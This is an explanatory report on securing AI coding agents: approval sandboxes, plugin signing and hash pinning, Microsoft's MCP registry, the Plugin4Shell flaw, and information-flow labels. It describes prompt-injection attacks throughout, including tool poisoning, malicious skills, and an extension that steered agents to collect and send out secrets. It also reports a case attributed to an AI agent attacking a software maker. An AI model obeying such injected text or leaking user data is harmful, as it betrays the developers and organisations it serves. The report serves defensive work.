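Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which an ordinary request can lead to harm. In the second, YoloFS-Ext, the harm is hidden inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. Each of its 102 dangerous tasks has a harmless twin with the same request and command, so a reviewer can't tell the two apart from the command alone.

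| Arrangement | Harm in SABER | Harm in YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | none |
| Claude Code with auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Code with Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own agent | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same agent and models. The researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, rather than Anthropic's models, so the table doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic supplies it. They also built YoloFS-Ext around harm that a command's text doesn't reveal, which is the weakness Caper addresses. The smaller gap on SABER is probably a better guide to Caper's benefit in ordinary work.

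Their other experiments help explain the result. When the reviewing model predicted the effects from the command and the files it used, harm fell to 3.9 per cent, but the model also blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless twins. When it had the actual effects to review, it approved nearly all of these. Timing also mattered. YoloFS, an earlier system, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and leaves it to undo any damage. Harm remained in 35.3 per cent of the dangerous tasks, mostly where the agent never undid anything.

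The reviewer in every test was a model rather than a real user. A person might find a short list of changed files easier to judge than a command, but that needs its own study. The delay seems acceptable, at least for commands that run quickly. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as the same reviewer took without a report, and the sandbox added roughly half a second to each approved command.

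Caper can undo changes only inside its container. A message to an outside server can't be recalled, so the trial has to run without a connection or with a substitute that records requests and returns placeholder answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that the trial could also allow connections to approved package sites, because restoring the snapshot removes whatever the command downloads from them. Data could still leave through an allowed site. An attacker could also write a program that does harm only after the trial, or spread the harm over several commands that look harmless. Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in this way.

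## Signing and pinning the add-ons a coding agent loads

A coding agent's sandbox often covers only shell commands. MCP servers and hooks can then run with all the developer's rights, so these add-ons are worth checking before they start. A code signature can show who published an add-on and whether anyone has changed it since. Pinning can also detect changes, but neither shows whether the add-on is safe. Someone has to examine it for that, and a sandbox can limit the harm if they miss something.

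### What an agent loads

Besides MCP servers and hooks, a coding agent can load skills and plugins. A skill is a folder of instructions in ordinary language, often with scripts and reference documents. The model reads the instructions when a task requires them. A plugin packages several of these add-ons so that a developer can install them together.

On 6 August 2026, companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and the maker of Cursor published a common plugin format, Agent Plugins 1.0. Developers can now build one plugin that works in every compatible agent, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). The format covers skills and MCP servers but not hooks, which agents handle too differently for a common standard. Each company sets its own rules for hooks. OpenAI, for example, allows them only in plugins that users install manually in the Codex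 desktop app.

The companies standardised the packaging but not the security checks. In *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, Kirschner (2026) lists publisher identity, signatures, permissions and sandboxing among the things left to each product. A plugin that one agent checks carefully may therefore run without checks in another.

Red Hat (2026) points out that a user who installs a Claude Code plugin accepts all its parts at once. A skill can call a command, which runs a script, which contacts an MCP server, and the user has approved none of these steps individually.

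### Why the signature has to cover the text

A project's settings can define an MCP server as a command that runs Python on a script in the project. Python is an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions from another file. The operating system can confirm that the interpreter has a valid signature, but this check doesn't cover the script or the setting that selected it. A stranger can therefore run any instructions through a program that passes every signature check.

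The Agent Plugins specification allows a plugin's server entry to name any program installed on the computer and pass it arguments, which the specification treats as plain text. A program that comes with the plugin must be inside the plugin's folder, but the specification states that this rule doesn't sandbox the running program.

ScreenConnect had a similar weakness on Windows, where a server address outside the signature determined who controlled the computer. Far more of a coding agent's behaviour depends on text outside the signature, and a skill may contain nothing else. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports an experiment by Yang and colleagues with 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96 per cent of the time on Gemini CLI and 72 to 74 per cent on Qwen Code, another coding agent. These rates apply once an agent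 has a malicious skill, and don't measure how many published skills are malicious.

SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes how a skill from a marketplace can influence which packages a coding agent adds to a project. A scan of the skill's own scripts could miss the harmful code, because it would be in a package that the agent downloads later.

A useful signature has to cover the command that starts a server, its arguments, any scripts, the skill's instructions and the descriptions of its tools. A publisher can do this by listing the hash of every file in the package and signing the list. Changing one word of a skill then invalidates the signature.

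Some settings, such as the location of a database, have to differ between computers, so the publisher can't sign their final values. The publisher can at least fix the parts that decide which code runs and let the user supply the rest. If a project replaces a fixed part, the agent should treat the result as a new add-on from the project's author.

Hashes can also protect text without a publisher's signature. samy-blog proposes a system called Seal, in which the agent checks a plugin's files against recorded hashes before loading the plugin. If a file has changed, the user sees the change and decides whether to accept it. This would reveal secret changes, but each legitimate update would also trigger another confirmation prompt.

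### Microsoft's registry for MCP servers

Microsoft has designed a Windows registry that agents can use to find MCP servers. It combines signatures with fixed descriptions and isolation, and is separate from the older Windows Registry, which stores system settings. A Windows proxy handles the traffic between agents and servers. The proxy verifies which program is calling, enforces permissions and records each interaction (Microsoft, 2025).

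Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025), published in May of that year, sets five requirements for a server to appear in the registry:

| Requirement | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Code signing | Shows who published the server and lets Microsoft revoke it |
| Fixed tool definitions | Stop a server from changing its tools while it runs |
| Security testing of its interfaces | Can find flaws in the functions that agents call |
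| Package identity | Gives Windows a reliable way to recognise the installed server |
| Declared privileges | Tell Windows and the user what access the server needs |

The second requirement deals with tool poisoning, a form of prompt injection. An MCP server describes each of its tools in text that the model reads. A server could describe a harmless tool when the user approves it and later add instructions to the description. Its program file would still have a valid signature, because the program produces the description only when it runs.

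Microsoft's solution puts the tool definitions in the server's manifest, a file that describes the package. In the MSIX package format for Windows apps, the signature covers the package's other files as well as the program, so it can protect the tool definitions too. The signature doesn't cover what a tool returns, so if a tool fetches a web page that contains a prompt injection, the injection still reaches the agent.

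### The separate session

The registry's other main protection, containment, limits what a server can do if its publisher is malicious. According to Microsoft's documentation, a contained server runs in a separate Windows session under its own user account. It has no direct access to the user's files, credentials, settings or open windows. It can use the internet, and it can run programs and read and change files inside its session.

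A server that needs the user's documents has to declare this in its package, and Windows then asks the user for permission. But the permission applies to the app that uses the server, such as a coding agent, so it covers every other server that app uses. If the user lets a document-search server read her files, an unrelated weather server in the same app can read them too. The weather server has internet access, so it could send the files to someone else.

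This arrangement could do more to limit the damage from a wrong answer. Chrome's original file picker let one renderer upload one chosen file, while this prompt can expose the user's files to servers she wasn't thinking about. Microsoft could limit the permission to one server, but the user would then have to answer more prompts.

To run in this session, a server has to be an .exe file in a package with its own identity. This rules out a script that relies on an interpreter already on the computer. A developer can package the script and interpreter together under one signature, but this takes extra work that other ways of distributing a server don't require.

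### What the preview enforces

Microsoft's documentation still described the registry as pre-release in May and June 2026, and its product page, *The secure, open platform for AI and agents*, still said in July that servers "will be" contained by default. In *Getting Started with MCP on Windows*, a developer describes having to use a test version of Windows and turn on its experimental agent features. The registry can't protect most developers until Microsoft makes it part of the standard version of Windows.

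The preview doesn't apply all five requirements equally:

| Requirement | State in the preview |
|---|---|
| Code signing | Part of the default policy |
| Fixed tool definitions | A contained server must list its tools in its manifest |
| Security testing of its interfaces | Not in the published list of requirements for contained servers |
| Package identity | Necessary for a contained server |
| Declared privileges | A server must declare which of the user's folders it wants |

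The apps that use these servers are also supposed to have a package identity, but Microsoft doesn't enforce this in the public preview. Microsoft's *快速入门*, the Chinese version of its quick-start guide, says the stable release will enforce it. A reliable identity matters because the user grants file access to an app.

Developers can also relax the checks. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes a bypass policy, available in Windows' developer mode, for testing servers that don't meet all the requirements. The later documentation names a setting, "Reduce protections for agent connectors", and warns that it gives servers more access. Administrators can choose which policy applies to a group of computers.

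A developer needs an option like this to test a server before packaging it. But developers are also the people most likely to use coding agents, and they can easily leave the setting on after testing. Smart App Control has the same problem. A safer option would exempt one server for a limited time.

### Servers outside the registry

The registry's rules cover only servers that an agent starts through it. Origin, a security company, notes that nobody has to register an MCP server with Windows. A coding agent can still read a configuration file and start the server itself.

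Microsoft instructs users of Windows Package Manager's MCP server to put the program's full path into mcp.json, a configuration file that the agent uses to start the program directly. The program may well have a valid signature, but the configuration file is unsigned, and anyone who can edit it can replace the path with another.

MCP bundles, a common package format for servers, aren't fully covered either. Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle* explains how to register one but warns that bundles can't run in the separate session. By default, agents can't reach them through the registry. A user therefore has to reduce the protections to use a bundle through Windows, and adding it directly to an agent bypasses the registry.

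The registry also does little to protect a developer who clones a stranger's project, because the project's settings can define a server outside the registry. The developer's only protection is then the agent's own trust prompt and approvals. The maker of a coding agent could close this gap on Windows by having the agent start local servers only through the registry. That would break many existing projects, so offering it as an option for organisations is a more realistic first step.

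### How a hash pins a plugin

Plugin marketplaces use a different method, which works on any operating system. A marketplace is a catalogue that lists where to fetch each plugin, often from a Git repository. It can pin a plugin to a commit, which is a saved snapshot of all the files in the repository. Git gives each commit a 40-character hash that depends on the contents of every file. If the marketplace records the hash of the commit a reviewer approved, any later change to the files produces a hash that doesn't match the recorded one.

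The pin covers skill instructions and configuration files as well as programs, provided they are in the repository, so it covers more than a signature on an .exe file does. But it doesn't identify the publisher, because anyone can compute a hash.

A version number doesn't offer the same protection, because the owner of a Git repository can attach a label such as "1.2" to one commit and later move it to another. On 19 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 version labels on a tool that runs the Trivy security scanner on build servers. Blake Crosley's *AI Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the labels then pointed to code that stole passwords and keys. Build servers set to fetch the tool by label received the malicious code, while those that used the hash of an earlier commit kept the original.

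Plugins aren't always pinned. Red Hat warns that someone who reinstalls an unpinned plugin gets whatever is in the repository's main branch at that moment. A malicious change there would reach every user who installed the plugin afterwards.

### Plugin4Shell

*Plugin4Shell*, by the security company AIR, explains that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI asked Git for a plugin's pinned commit but didn't verify that the files on disk belonged to it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make an agent install different code while the agent still reported the approved version. AIR found the flaw in May 2026, told the vendors in June and published it on 17 September.

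After fetching the files, the agent should have worked out which commit they belonged to and stopped if its hash differed from the pin. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as a single line of code. Many antivirus products had made a similar mistake, and were less likely to flag malware if it carried a copied signature. In both cases the cryptography worked, but the software didn't use it to check the file.

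AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace approved a new version of an installed plugin, the agent repeated the faulty step without involving the user. The attack still worked only if the user had already installed the plugin and the attacker controlled its repository, either as its author or by taking over someone else's account.

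A marketplace couldn't repair the flaw, because the agent itself has to do the checking. The vendors responded differently:

| Agent | Fix | What the vendor has said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, June 2026 | The release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | The list of changes includes a check on pinned plugins |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported by late September | GitHub says its own platform blocks the problem |
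| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it for most users |

GitHub's answer is partly right, because its platform rejects the repository arrangement that deceived three of the agents. Plugins hosted there were therefore safe from that form of the attack. But according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Gemini CLI had a different form of the flaw, which AIR says GitHub's rule doesn't prevent. For the other three agents, then, AIR's claim that anyone installing plugins from a marketplace was exposed is too broad.

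Google advises users to switch to its newer agent, Antigravity. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Antigravity doesn't have the pinning system that the attack exploits. The absence of pinning removes the flaw, but Antigravity then needs another way to keep an approved plugin from changing.

None of the four vendors had published a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no CVE number, according to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026). The version number for Claude Code comes from AIR, which says Anthropic confirmed the fix on 17 June. An administrator who used the release notes to decide which updates were urgent would have had no reason to prioritise the fix.

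AIR has a commercial reason to stress the danger, because it sells a marketplace and a filtering product for agent add-ons and says in its disclosure that customers who used them weren't affected. However, Codex's public changelog supports AIR's account, and the flaw is simple enough for others to check. AIR also cites its earlier finding that 925 skills in use, reaching 134,000 agents, had been hijacked through the repositories behind them. That suggests attackers could gain the control they need for Plugin4Shell, but those agents weren't victims of it.

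### What a correct pin leaves out

An add-on can pass the agent's hash check and still be harmful, because a reviewer may have approved a harmful version. AIR tested this by submitting its own skill to a popular marketplace and promoting it with an Instagram advertisement. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, reports that the skill reached about 26,000 agents and that every scanner AIR tried had marked it as safe. The skill was a demonstration and collected only users' email addresses.

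Hashing a skill's files also doesn't cover the pages they link to. This skill relied on an external link, and whoever controls the linked page can change it after the review, giving the agent new instructions while the skill's files and hash stay the same. Apple's notarization has the same gap when an approved app downloads its harmful part later. A reviewer can reject skills that fetch instructions from elsewhere, or require the instructions to be included in the skill's files, but many legitimate skills need current information from the web.

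Pinning also delays good updates. If a plugin has a security flaw, users keep the flawed version until the marketplace approves a new commit. A marketplace that approves every update automatically avoids the delay, but its pins no longer show that anyone has reviewed the code.

### VS Code extensions and a stolen publishing account

VS Code already has many of these protections for its extensions. Microsoft's Marketplace signs each extension when its publisher uploads it, and VS Code verifies the signature during installation. The signature covers the whole package, so it shows that nobody has altered the extension since it left the Marketplace. VS Code also prompts users to confirm that they trust an outside publisher the first time they install one of its extensions. A badge marks publishers that have proved they own a particular web domain.

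These checks concern the publisher and the package. For safety, Microsoft scans uploads for malware and can remove a harmful extension from users' computers, but an extension it accepts runs with the editor's full rights. The different kinds of add-on compare as follows:

| Add-on | Who published it? | Is it unchanged? | What limits the harm if it isn't safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained server in the Windows registry | Package signature | Package signature | A separate Windows session |
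| Pinned plugin | The repository's address, which isn't proof of identity | Commit hash, if the agent checks it | Depends on the agent |
| VS Code extension | Marketplace account, sometimes with a verified domain | Marketplace signature | Removal after discovery |
| Server defined in a project's settings | No built-in check | No built-in check | Often nothing after approval |

In early 2026, an attacker released a malicious VS Code extension through the account of a real publisher, Aqua Security, which makes Trivy. The attacker exploited a badly configured build process to steal an access token, a credential that lets software act for an account. Pillar Security reports that the attacker used the token to publish version 1.8.12 of the company's extension on Open VSX, a marketplace separate from Microsoft's. They also deleted 97 releases of Trivy, and the whole attack took less than 45 minutes,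 according to Pillar Security.

Grith's *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension* reports that the VS Code extension contained a prompt injection. It tried to make coding agents already on the victims' computers collect sensitive information and send it out. Grith dates the episode to between 20 February and 2 March, and considers it the first known case in which an AI agent compromised a software maker and turned that company's product against other agents. Part of Grith's evidence that the attacker was an AI agent is the account's own profile, in which an attacker can write anything.

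A marketplace signature would not have stopped the attacker, because the marketplace signs whatever arrives from the publisher's account. A check on the publisher's identity would also have passed. Stolen certificates cause the same problem on Windows, but here the attacker needed only permission to publish, not a signing key. Aqua Security could have made the theft less useful by keeping that permission out of the build process or requiring a second person to approve each release.

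In May 2026, TeamPCP similarly used a legitimate channel, the official marketplace for Jenkins (a program that runs build servers), to release a tampered version of a Checkmarx security plugin. Techzine's *Checkmarx Jenkins plugin compromised in new supply chain attack* reports that Checkmarx told its customers to use only a version from December 2025. A build server already pinned to that version would not have installed the tampered one.

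This is a reason for coding agents not to install every new plugin version the moment it appears. Waiting several days would give other people time to notice a hijacked release, though it would help less against malware that stays hidden for months. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, and someone other than the plugin's publisher would have to decide which updates qualify, because an attacker with the publisher's account could label any update urgent.

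## Recording where an agent's files and text came from

Signatures and pins help with add-ons that a publisher has packaged. A coding agent also reads and runs much unsigned material, such as source code, web pages and error messages. Origin marks could at least record which material came from strangers. Windows and macOS already use such marks to decide when to check a download, but a coding agent's marks would also have to survive cloning, copying and summarising, which is much harder.

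### Visual Studio's trust settings

Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger development environment, has shown a warning for projects from unfamiliar locations since 2002. When a developer opens a project, Visual Studio runs a partial build to work out how its parts fit together, and a build can run commands that the project defines. Microsoft's *Improving developer security with Visual Studio 2022* (2021) therefore treats building code as equivalent to running it. In 2015, Visual Studio began using the Mark of the Web for files outside a project, but this caused problems because programs applied the mark inconsistently.

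Attackers were exploiting the build step by early 2021. Weidemann (2021), in *New campaign targeting security researchers*, described a group that Google attributed to the North Korean government. The group set up a research blog and several Twitter profiles, got to know security researchers and proposed working together on a vulnerability. It then sent them a Visual Studio project that ran malware when they built it. According to Microsoft, the group had given the malware a file name that made it look like a database. The group contacted people through Twitter, LinkedIn, Telegram, Discord, Keybase and email, so the program that saved a project would have determined whether it carried a mark of its origin.

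Microsoft cited these attacks when it redesigned the trust settings that August. A preview version let a developer trust a folder, a Git repository or everything from a repository's owner. Trusting an owner is useful because developers can usually tell whether their employer wrote the code more easily than they can judge the contents of each new folder. Microsoft's current documentation, *Configure trust settings for files and folders*, describes trust settings only for folders. By default, Visual Studio warns when it detects the Mark of the Web. The developer can also set it to ask about everything outside her trusted folders.

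### What Git and command-line downloads leave behind

The default setting misses the most common way of getting a project, `git clone`. *Attacking Visual Studio for Initial Access* (2023), by Outflank, a security company that simulates attacks, points out that cloning doesn't set the Mark of the Web. Visual Studio therefore warns a developer who downloads a project as a ZIP file in her browser and unpacks it in Windows Explorer, but not if she clones the same project. The version of curl included with Windows doesn't set the mark either.

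On a Mac, an app that isn't sandboxed generally has to add the quarantine attribute itself. Git and curl normally run outside Apple's app sandbox, so they probably don't add it. Marking can depend on the app on Windows too. The messaging app Signal already added the attribute on macOS, but it didn't write the Windows mark until a code change, *Windows: mark downloads as "from the internet"*. If writing the Windows mark fails, Signal logs a warning and carries on, leaving the file unmarked.

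A coding agent gets most of its files through commands like these, so it would find very few existing marks to rely on. If Git added the Windows mark to every cloned file, that would help Visual Studio, but a program started from a command shell would still skip the checks. The mark also doesn't always stay attached to its file. On some network drives, for example, it becomes a separate file beside the original, as Oracle's *Zone.Identifier Files Created on File Storage Mounted Drive* explains.

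### A sketch of origin marks for cloned projects

A coding agent could keep its own record of where files came from. In the rough design sketched here, the agent labels every clone with its source, keeps the clone's project settings inactive until someone approves them, and copies the label to any file derived from the project.

The software around the model would have to write the record, because a prompt injection could mislead the model. The record would also have to be kept outside the project, where the agent's sandboxed commands can't change it. Git already stores the address a project was cloned from, but it does so in the project's own folder, so a command that can write to that folder can alter the address.

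text/plain warns that another Windows program may open a download before the mark is in place, and recommends saving the file in a randomly named folder, marking it, and only then moving it. An agent could clone projects in the same way. text/plain also advises programs to ask Windows for a file's zone instead of reading the mark themselves. Until Microsoft fixed it in February 2024, the code for internet shortcuts looked only for the mark, so it treated an unmarked shortcut on an attacker's server as local and suppressed a security prompt. Every part of a coding agent should likewise use the same function to look up a file's origin.

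Suppose a developer asks her agent to clone a charting tool from a stranger's account, find out why it fails on her data, and reuse one of its scripts in her own project.

| Step | What the agent does under this design |
|---|---|
| Clones the tool | Records the address and commit, and labels the project as a stranger's |
| Opens the project | Reads the code but leaves the project's MCP servers, hooks and permission rules off |
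| Runs the tests | Uses a sandbox without network access, and labels every file the tests write |
| Copies the script into her project | Gives the copy the same label |
| Runs the copy a week later | Uses the strict sandbox again, although she trusts the folder it is now in |

The last two steps are the main advantage over a folder-trust prompt, which would treat the copied script like the developer's own work. The label would also help if she cloned the tool into a parent folder she had already trusted. It might have stopped SymJack, where a disguised copy added dangerous settings to a trusted project, provided the agent's record carried over to the copy.

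The design could also reduce the number of prompts. A company could list its own repositories as approved, so that their settings take effect immediately for every employee. But harmful code could still come from an approved address if a maintainer accepted a stranger's changes or an attacker took over the account.

The record has gaps too. If the developer copies the script in her file manager, the agent has no record of where the copy came from. If she commits the script to a shared repository, her colleagues get it without the label. The agent could recognise an exact copy by comparing hashes, but not an edited one. It is also unclear what counts as a derived file. If the agent reads the script and writes its own version in another language, the new file contains none of the original text, yet a stranger has influenced it.

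### How labels on text work

Even when a project's settings are inactive, the agent can still read the project's documentation, which could contain a prompt injection. Information-flow control deals with this by attaching labels to data, tracking the labels as the data moves, and checking them before the agent acts. Two research systems from 2025, Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, apply it to agents.

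*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that gives each piece of data two labels. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces are, and only people who may read both may read the result. For example, if Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

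FIDES checks these labels before the agent uses a tool. An action with real consequences, such as a bank transfer, can go ahead only if trusted data led to it. The agent can send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

In a simple agent, these checks would block a lot of legitimate work. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to her manager. Once the model reads an email from outside, the whole conversation becomes untrusted and the agent can no longer send anything. FIDES therefore stores the emails in variables and gives the main model only the variables' names. A separate model without tools writes the summary, and FIDES stores it in another variable. The main model then sends that variable's contents to the manager without having read any text that could have changed the recipient.

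An injection could still make the separate model write a misleading summary, but it couldn't choose a new action. Some tasks depend on what an email contains, such as whether it asks for a meeting. For these, the separate model can return just yes or no, which is too short to carry an injection.

CaMeL plans the task before any untrusted data arrives. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short Python program for the task (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). A quarantined model processes the untrusted data. The software that runs the program tracks which values depend on which sources and checks its policies at each tool call. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step.

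*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL can also stop leaks through a channel that a sandbox allows, such as email, because it checks where the data being sent came from.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model. They ran the tasks with and without prompt injections:

| Arrangement | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
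|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent without checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Simple agent with labels and checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In runs without attacks, averaged over the four areas, the simple agent completed about 84 per cent of tasks without checks and 42 per cent with them. FIDES completed 50 per cent. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES's lead over the simple agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so current ones may lose fewer tasks to the checks.

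The security came from the checks. When the researchers turned them off, FIDES let 21 attacks through because the main model could open the variables. The zero in the table also needs some caution, because the researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. Someone labelling real data won't know where the next attack will come from.

FIDES also doesn't prevent every leak. It controls what the agent sends directly, but an observer who can see which tools the agent uses may infer something about the private data that influenced its choices. Costa and colleagues accept this because blocking such leaks would rule out too many useful actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that an attacker can extract data efficiently this way.

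### Why coding is harder

AgentDojo has no programming tasks, but its banking tasks suggest how FIDES might handle them. In many of the banking tasks, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked these tasks, as designed, because the file was untrusted. Coding agents routinely follow instructions they read in files, such as a project's build instructions.

Planning the whole task in advance, as CaMeL does, is also awkward for programming. An agent that has to fix a failing test can't choose which file to change until it has read the error, and its first fix may produce a different error. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets untrusted information influence the work during the task, but only in small amounts. Its Explore Agent reads everything but can't run anything. It sends short hints to a Safe Agent, which can run commands but doesn't receive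 the untrusted text.

They tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from GitHub projects, after adding instructions to the bug reports that told the agent to write or delete a file. They report that Twin Agent prevented the attacks while completing a high share of the tasks. It removes injections by cutting off long hints, which assumes that an injection has to be long to succeed against the latest models. This protection is weaker than a fixed rule about which actions are allowed, because someone may find a short injection that works.

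The coding test also treated only the bug report as untrusted, so the Safe Agent could read the whole repository and the output of every command. This arrangement suits a developer who maintains her own project and receives reports from strangers. If she has cloned a stranger's project, the untrusted text is in the repository, and hiding it from the Safe Agent would leave it with very little to work on.

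### Chrome's limits for browsing agents

Browsers have an advantage here because they already separate data by website. An agent that works across several sites can undo this separation, since text on one site may cause it to fetch private data from another. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google limits Chrome's agent to sites relevant to the task.

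The design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. If a user wants the ingredients for a recipe, the agent could read the recipe site but fill a basket only at the shop's site. A separate component decides which sites belong on the lists, and it receives no web content that could mislead it. Chrome also hides from the model any parts of a page that come from unlisted sites, such as advertisements. In the first version, Google implemented only the list of sites where the agent can both read and act.

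Google also has a label for individual tools. WebMCP lets a website offer tools to an agent in the browser, and the site can attach the hint `untrustedContentHint` to a tool that may return text from strangers, such as user comments. Google (2026) advises agents to mark this text before the model reads it, either by putting it between special tags or encoding it. Encoding makes the text about a third longer but prevents an attacker from faking the closing tag.

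The hint doesn't block anything. It relies on the agent to pass it on and on the model to follow the instruction about marked text. Malicious sites have no reason to use it, and legitimate sites may misuse it. In W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the draft minutes of a standards meeting, one participant warned that publishers who don't want agents on their pages would mark all their articles as untrusted and all their advertisements as trusted. Google's sample instructions avoid the problem by treating everything that arrives through WebMCP as untrusted.

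*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes tests of several unnamed browsers with built-in agents. The company found that, without firm limits, text on one page could make an agent retrieve data from another site where the user was logged in. Agents reused the user's logins automatically, so the other site treated the request as the user's.

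Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every site and file that had contributed to a conversation. The agent could contact any site if the list was empty, and only the listed site if there was one. With two or more, it could contact none, because nobody could tell which source had influenced the model.

This rule is simple and doesn't depend on the model, but it is too strict for most coding work. An agent that had read a GitHub project and one page of documentation from elsewhere couldn't download a package. Labels by site are also too coarse to separate trusted and untrusted text on the same site. Trail of Bits used a malicious direct message to get an agent to leak a user's Instagram contacts, and that message came from the same site as her friends' messages. GitHub likewise hosts both a developer's own code and a stranger's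 comments on it.

### Summaries and lost labels

Labels help only as long as every program that handles the data keeps them. Language models make this difficult because they paraphrase and combine what they read. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can be lost this way, but that treating everything the model writes as untrusted could prevent much of its useful work.

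Peters-Gill and colleagues show how a summary can lose its untrusted label even when every agent uses CaMeL. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent reads the applicants' data, which contains an injection, and a second agent has it summarised. Both correctly treat the data as untrusted. The second agent then puts the summary into its instructions to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent trusts its instructions, so it follows the injection and also emails the data to the attacker.

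The researchers pass instructions and data between agents separately, so the data keeps its label. In their benchmark, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used it on its own, and none with the separate data channel. Losing the label between agents therefore made little difference to these attacks, but a capable attacker could target that weakness. Agents also completed fewer tasks with the separate channel, though the drop was modest with the strongest models.

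The record of where text came from can also be lost between sessions. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES discards its labels at the end of a run. If an agent saves a note from a stranger's web page, it may treat that note as its own knowledge in a new session. *MemLineage* stores the label with the note. A coding agent would need this for any notes it keeps about a project.

### When almost everything is untrusted

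The safest way to handle summaries is to give the whole session the strictest label of anything the agent has read. Suppose, for illustration, that each item an agent reads has an independent 90 per cent chance of being trusted. The chance that it has read nothing untrusted is about 12 per cent after 20 items (0.9²⁰) and below 1 per cent after 44. A coding agent can easily read that many files and error messages in one task, so nearly every long session would end up untrusted, and the label would no longer help the agent distinguish risky actions from ordinary ones.

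*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion". It suggests that a valid signature on documentation or on a maintainer's changes might justify a less restrictive label. Code signatures would then have a use beyond installation, but someone would still have to decide how much influence each signer should have.

A system can also label individual items instead of the whole session. *AgentKernel* (2026) does this for an agent's memory, but has to work out which sources each item came from. An attacker can write text that obscures an item's sources, and the item may then get too lenient a label. *AgentKernel* therefore also has the operating system enforce a list of permitted actions, which applies even when the label is wrong.

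A user could also remove labels herself. In *PerMIT* (2026), untrusted text in an agent's memory becomes trusted only after the system displays it and the user confirms it. The system then saves exactly the displayed text as a new entry and leaves the original untrusted. Confirming displayed text is much narrower than trusting a folder, because she can read everything she approves. But she may not recognise a harmful instruction in a page of technical notes, and frequent requests would again lead to habituation.
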